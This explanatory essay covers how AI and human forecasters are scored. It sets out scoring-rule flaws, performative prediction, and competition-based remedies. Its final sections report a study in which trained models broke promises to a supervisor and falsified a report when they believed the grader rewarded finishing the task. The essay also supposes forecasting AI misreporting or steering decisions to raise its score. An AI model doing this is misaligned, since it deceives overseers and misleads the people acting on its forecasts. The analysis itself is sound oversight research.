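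Metaculus also compares ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the results published in December, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though they still took the top four places when forecasters were ranked individually. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead on a yes/no question means giving the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the rival, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more.

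ForecastBench results are similar. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters answered questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

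### What holds at any level of skill

Some defences rely on arithmetic that holds however capable the predictor is, but each also depends on a person getting certain facts right.

| Defence | What holds at any level of skill | What a judge still has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| One designated entry | Extra entries earn no bonus | Two accounts that belong to one predictor |
| Full-record scoring | Skipping or hiding a question brings no gain | Predictions missing from the register |
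| Proper scoring rule | Reporting p while believing q costs (p − q)² under the Brier score | A floor or cut-off that makes the formula improper |
| Betting at fixed odds | Luck alone reaches 20 units at most 5% of the time | A reference forecast that is wrong |

The last column becomes less reliable as predictors improve. The CDC used its multibin influenza score for several seasons, although a computer search would have quickly found the score's flaw. If a developer trains an AI system on such a score, the system can learn to exploit the flaw even if nobody has noticed it.

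Vague wording causes trouble under a proper score too, because the score rewards an accurate probability for the judge's ruling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) reproduces a betting-market question on whether the Israel–Iran ceasefire of June 2025 would be broken. Its rules excluded intercepted missiles, artillery fire and attacks by proxy groups. A forecaster should therefore report the chance of a "yes" under those rules, which may be far from the chance that fighting resumes. If the rules are unclear, a capable predictor will do best by predicting how the judge will read them, and anyone who takes its forecast to be about the war itself will be misled.

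A capable predictor can also infer answers that the judges revealed without realizing it. Developers who don't want to wait for events often backtest a model by asking it about the past as if it were still the future. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known, it must be "no". They found that such reasoning settled at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another.

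Search engines leak information less visibly. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only in the pandemic. A judge could check the date of every page and find nothing wrong. Asking about events that haven't happened yet solves this problem and makes the test a blind competition again.

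### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that a proper score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast can't affect q, the chance of the event. Researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast affects its own outcome.

Suppose a famous forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will fail this year. Worried customers withdraw their money, so the real chance of failure becomes

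q = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If she says 60%, the chance is 60%, and no other forecast is accurate in this way. But her expected Brier loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.30 − 0.1p,

which falls as p rises. The accurate forecast has an expected loss of 0.24. If she says 100%, the chance of failure rises to 80% and her expected loss falls to 0.20. The score therefore rewards her both for exaggerating and for making the failure more likely.

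A predictor can also influence events through someone who takes its advice. Suppose a city can choose between two plans for a railway line. Plan A has a 60% chance of finishing on time and plan B has 10%. The city asks an AI system for both probabilities and picks the plan with the higher one. If the system answers honestly, the city picks A and the system's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it gives 5% for A and 10% for B, the city picks B and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The city never discovers that the forecast for A was false because it never builds A.

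One remedy is to choose the plan partly at random. The city gives each plan some chance π of being chosen, and divides the system's score by the π of the plan it builds. Each plan then contributes π × (score/π), which equals its score, to the expected total. The system gains nothing by changing π, so it does best to be honest about both plans. However, the city must commit to sometimes building a line that it expects to be late, and few governments would agree to that.

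### Making predictors compete

A joint scoring rule makes each predictor's score depend on the other predictors' reports as well as its own. The version that deals with influence is zero-sum, because each predictor gets its own score minus the average score of its rivals.

Suppose two AI systems both know the true chances for the railway plans, and the city averages their forecasts. If both are honest, the city picks plan A and the systems tie. Steering the city to plan B would make the outcome easier to predict, but it would improve both scores equally, so neither would gain an advantage.

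A false forecast would also hurt the score of the system that made it. If one system forecasts 5% for plan A, the average for A is still 32.5%, the city still picks A, and that system finishes 0.30 points behind its rival. It could make the city pick plan B only by forecasting close to 0% for A and more than 50% for B, which would leave it at least 0.16 points behind.

With more than two predictors, averaging their forecasts can fail. If nine of ten understate plan A, one honest forecast may not raise the average enough to get it chosen. The city can instead judge each plan by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it. One honest predictor is then enough to get plan A chosen, and that predictor outscores all the others when the city builds the line.

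The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The predictors have the same beliefs. Suppose the rival knows nothing and says 50% for both plans. The informed system expects to beat it by (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 if the city builds A, and by (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16 if it builds B. By saying 5% for A, it brings the average for A down to 27.5%, below the 30% for B, and gets the plan on which its lead is larger.
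- Each predictor treats its rival's report as fixed. Two copies of one model would satisfy the first assumption. But if each reasons that the other will report whatever it reports, their scores will always be equal, and honesty earns them nothing.
- Predictors can affect events only through their forecasts. An AI agent that can also send messages or spend money could cause something that its rival didn't expect, and the zero-sum score would reward it for the surprise.

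The city also needs good forecasts of what would happen under each plan. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

The bank has no list of plans to choose from, so the competition has to work differently, with one forecaster publishing first and a rival then submitting a sealed forecast. If the first says 100%, the rival knows that this makes the chance 80%, submits 80%, and wins by 0.04 points. The first forecaster can avoid losing only by saying 60%. But some situations have several self-fulfilling forecasts. A bank might have a 5% chance of failing if people expect it to survive and a 95% chance if they expect it to fail.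 Both forecasts would be accurate, and the zero-sum score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the 5% forecast, which would make the bank likely to survive.

So far, only proofs and small simulations support this remedy. In one simulation, a decision-maker chose among eight actions using forecasts from a small neural network. When training rewarded only accuracy, the network's forecasts became less accurate across the actions as a whole, because it learned to steer the choice. With a zero-sum reward, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. No AI system is known to have steered a real event to improve its score in any of the competitions discussed here, so this worry is theoretical for now.

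### One misreport in a thousand

A capable predictor could be honest almost all the time and misreport only when much depends on the answer. Suppose it believes that a chemical plant has a 90% chance of leaking but reports 10%. This raises its expected Brier loss on that question by 0.8² = 0.64, but its expected average loss over 1,000 questions by only 0.00064.

If the developer earns $100,000 × (1 − average loss), the misreport costs the developer $64. Anyone who would gain more than that from keeping the plant open has a reason to pay for the misreport. The logarithmic score is not much better at deterring it, since under that score the misreport raises the average loss by 0.00176.

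The average score would not reveal such a habit either. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, a judge who knew exactly what average an honest predictor should get would need about 880,000 questions before this predictor's average differed from it by two standard errors. The predictor would have misreported on about 880 of those questions.

The score on the question itself is more informative, but a single bad result has many possible causes. Alexander gives an example of a forecast that was too low. He says that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, within the year. A 5% forecast loses 0.90 if the event happens, which adds 0.0009 to an average over 1,000 questions. A judge who sees only the score can't tell whether a forecaster was unlucky,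 mistaken or dishonest. Nothing here suggests dishonesty, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Organisers can give important questions more weight. If the question about the plant counts 100 times as much as each of the other 999, it makes up 100/1,099 of the total weight, and the misreport raises the expected average by 0.058. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score as long as the organisers fix the weights in advance.

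But the weights make the rest of the record less useful. With these figures, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 110 questions. Organisers also can't weight many questions heavily, because if 100 questions each count 100 times as much as the others, a single misreport raises the average by less than 0.006. And perhaps no weight is large enough to offset the profit from keeping a dangerous plant open.

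Weighting also requires organisers to know which questions matter, and a more capable predictor may know this before they do. A question about the supply of one industrial chemical might look trivial to the organisers, while the predictor knows that a vaccine depends on it.

A better safeguard for a single important decision is to compare the forecast with others before acting on it. If every other forecaster gives 90% and one system gives 10%, the disagreement is obvious without any scoring. But a better forecaster is valuable precisely when it disagrees with the others. Judges who always overrule it would lose that benefit, so they need some way to check its reasons.

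The danger of deliberate, well-timed misreports is also still theoretical. But a long and excellent record isn't strong evidence against it if most of the questions gave the predictor no incentive to lie.

### Right predictions and wrong explanations

Forecasters usually explain their forecasts, and a judge who has seen many correct predictions may start to trust the explanations as well. Harford notes that experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification, and that predictions help to test it. They do so only if a rival explanation would have led to different predictions. After any number of predictions,

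odds between two explanations = initial odds × (probability the first gave the outcomes / probability the second gave them).

If both explanations imply the same forecasts, the ratio is always 1, and a million successes leave the odds where they started.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Suppose that 30% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 1% at another of the same size. A program that uses only the hospital's mark to forecast 30% or 1% is perfectly calibrated. Its average Brier loss is 0.110, compared with 0.131 for someone who gives every patient the overall rate of 15.5%. The program could explain each forecast with a paragraph about cloudy patches in the lungs, and blind tests on new patients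 from the same two hospitals would never reveal that the explanation was false.

A judge can expose it by finding a case where the explanations predict different results. If the program's forecast depends on the lungs, covering the hospital's mark should not change it. The judge has to think of the mark first, which takes some insight.

The same problem affects forecasts about policy. In Alexander's example, someone asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The correct answer may be yes because a bad economy in 2026 makes a Democratic win more likely and continues into 2027. An accurate forecast doesn't show that voting for Democrats harms the economy.

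Real elections happen only once, so judges can't check what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore turning to Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and replay it as often as they like. This lets them check what an AI system said about a decision's effects, even if the player didn't make that decision. It is unclear how far results from a game will carry over to politics.

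### Whether trained models pursue the score

Højmark and colleagues used a similar method to study why language models behave as they do, changing one thing and observing the effect. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

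To separate them, the researchers changed what the models believed:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what the grader prefers and what someone else prefers, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. In one set, the grader likes one style of computer code and the leadership likes another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described only preferences, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
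3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each used a given style. If the copies follow the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is reward-seeking on those tasks.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but worked less well for a model trained to please users.

They then tested four stages from a training run of OpenAI's o3, using a version without safety training. Later stages sided more with the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between users and the leadership, or between either of them and European law.

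The clearest result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

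A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The late model behaved honestly in the 9% condition, but largely because it believed the grader wanted honesty. Testing it only under that belief would have made it seem far more honest than it was.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model the public used. Højmark and colleagues did not test forecasting.

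The move to forecasting also changes what reward-seeking would do. If the score is proper, the forecasts can't affect events, and the judges settle every question correctly, a model that cares only about its score will report exactly what it believes, so reward-seeking does no harm. It becomes dangerous when one of these conditions fails, as with the bank and the railway, where it gives a model a motive to influence events. Reward-seeking would not explain a rare misreport about a chemical plant, because misreporting lowers the expected score. A model would need some other goal to make the lower score worthwhile.

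Developers train forecasters by reinforcement learning, and sometimes reward them for something other than predicting the outcome. Levy trained small language models on 512 questions from the betting site Polymarket and rewarded them for matching the market's current price. His smallest model improved its average score from −1.66 to about −0.42, where higher is better, and passed a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored −0.62. In a separate set-up, where models could look things up in old versions of Wikipedia, he rewarded them for predicting actual outcomes, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. He attributes this mainly to the luck in single outcomes, which makes them a noisy training signal.

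The market price is therefore a convenient reward, but a model could earn it by predicting what traders think instead of what will happen. The two forecasts would usually agree, so they would be hard to tell apart with an ordinary test. Højmark's method might distinguish them. Researchers could train one copy of a forecasting model on documents saying that the grader uses market prices while users want the most accurate forecast, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They could then ask both copies about events on which the market is known to be biased and see whether their forecasts differ.
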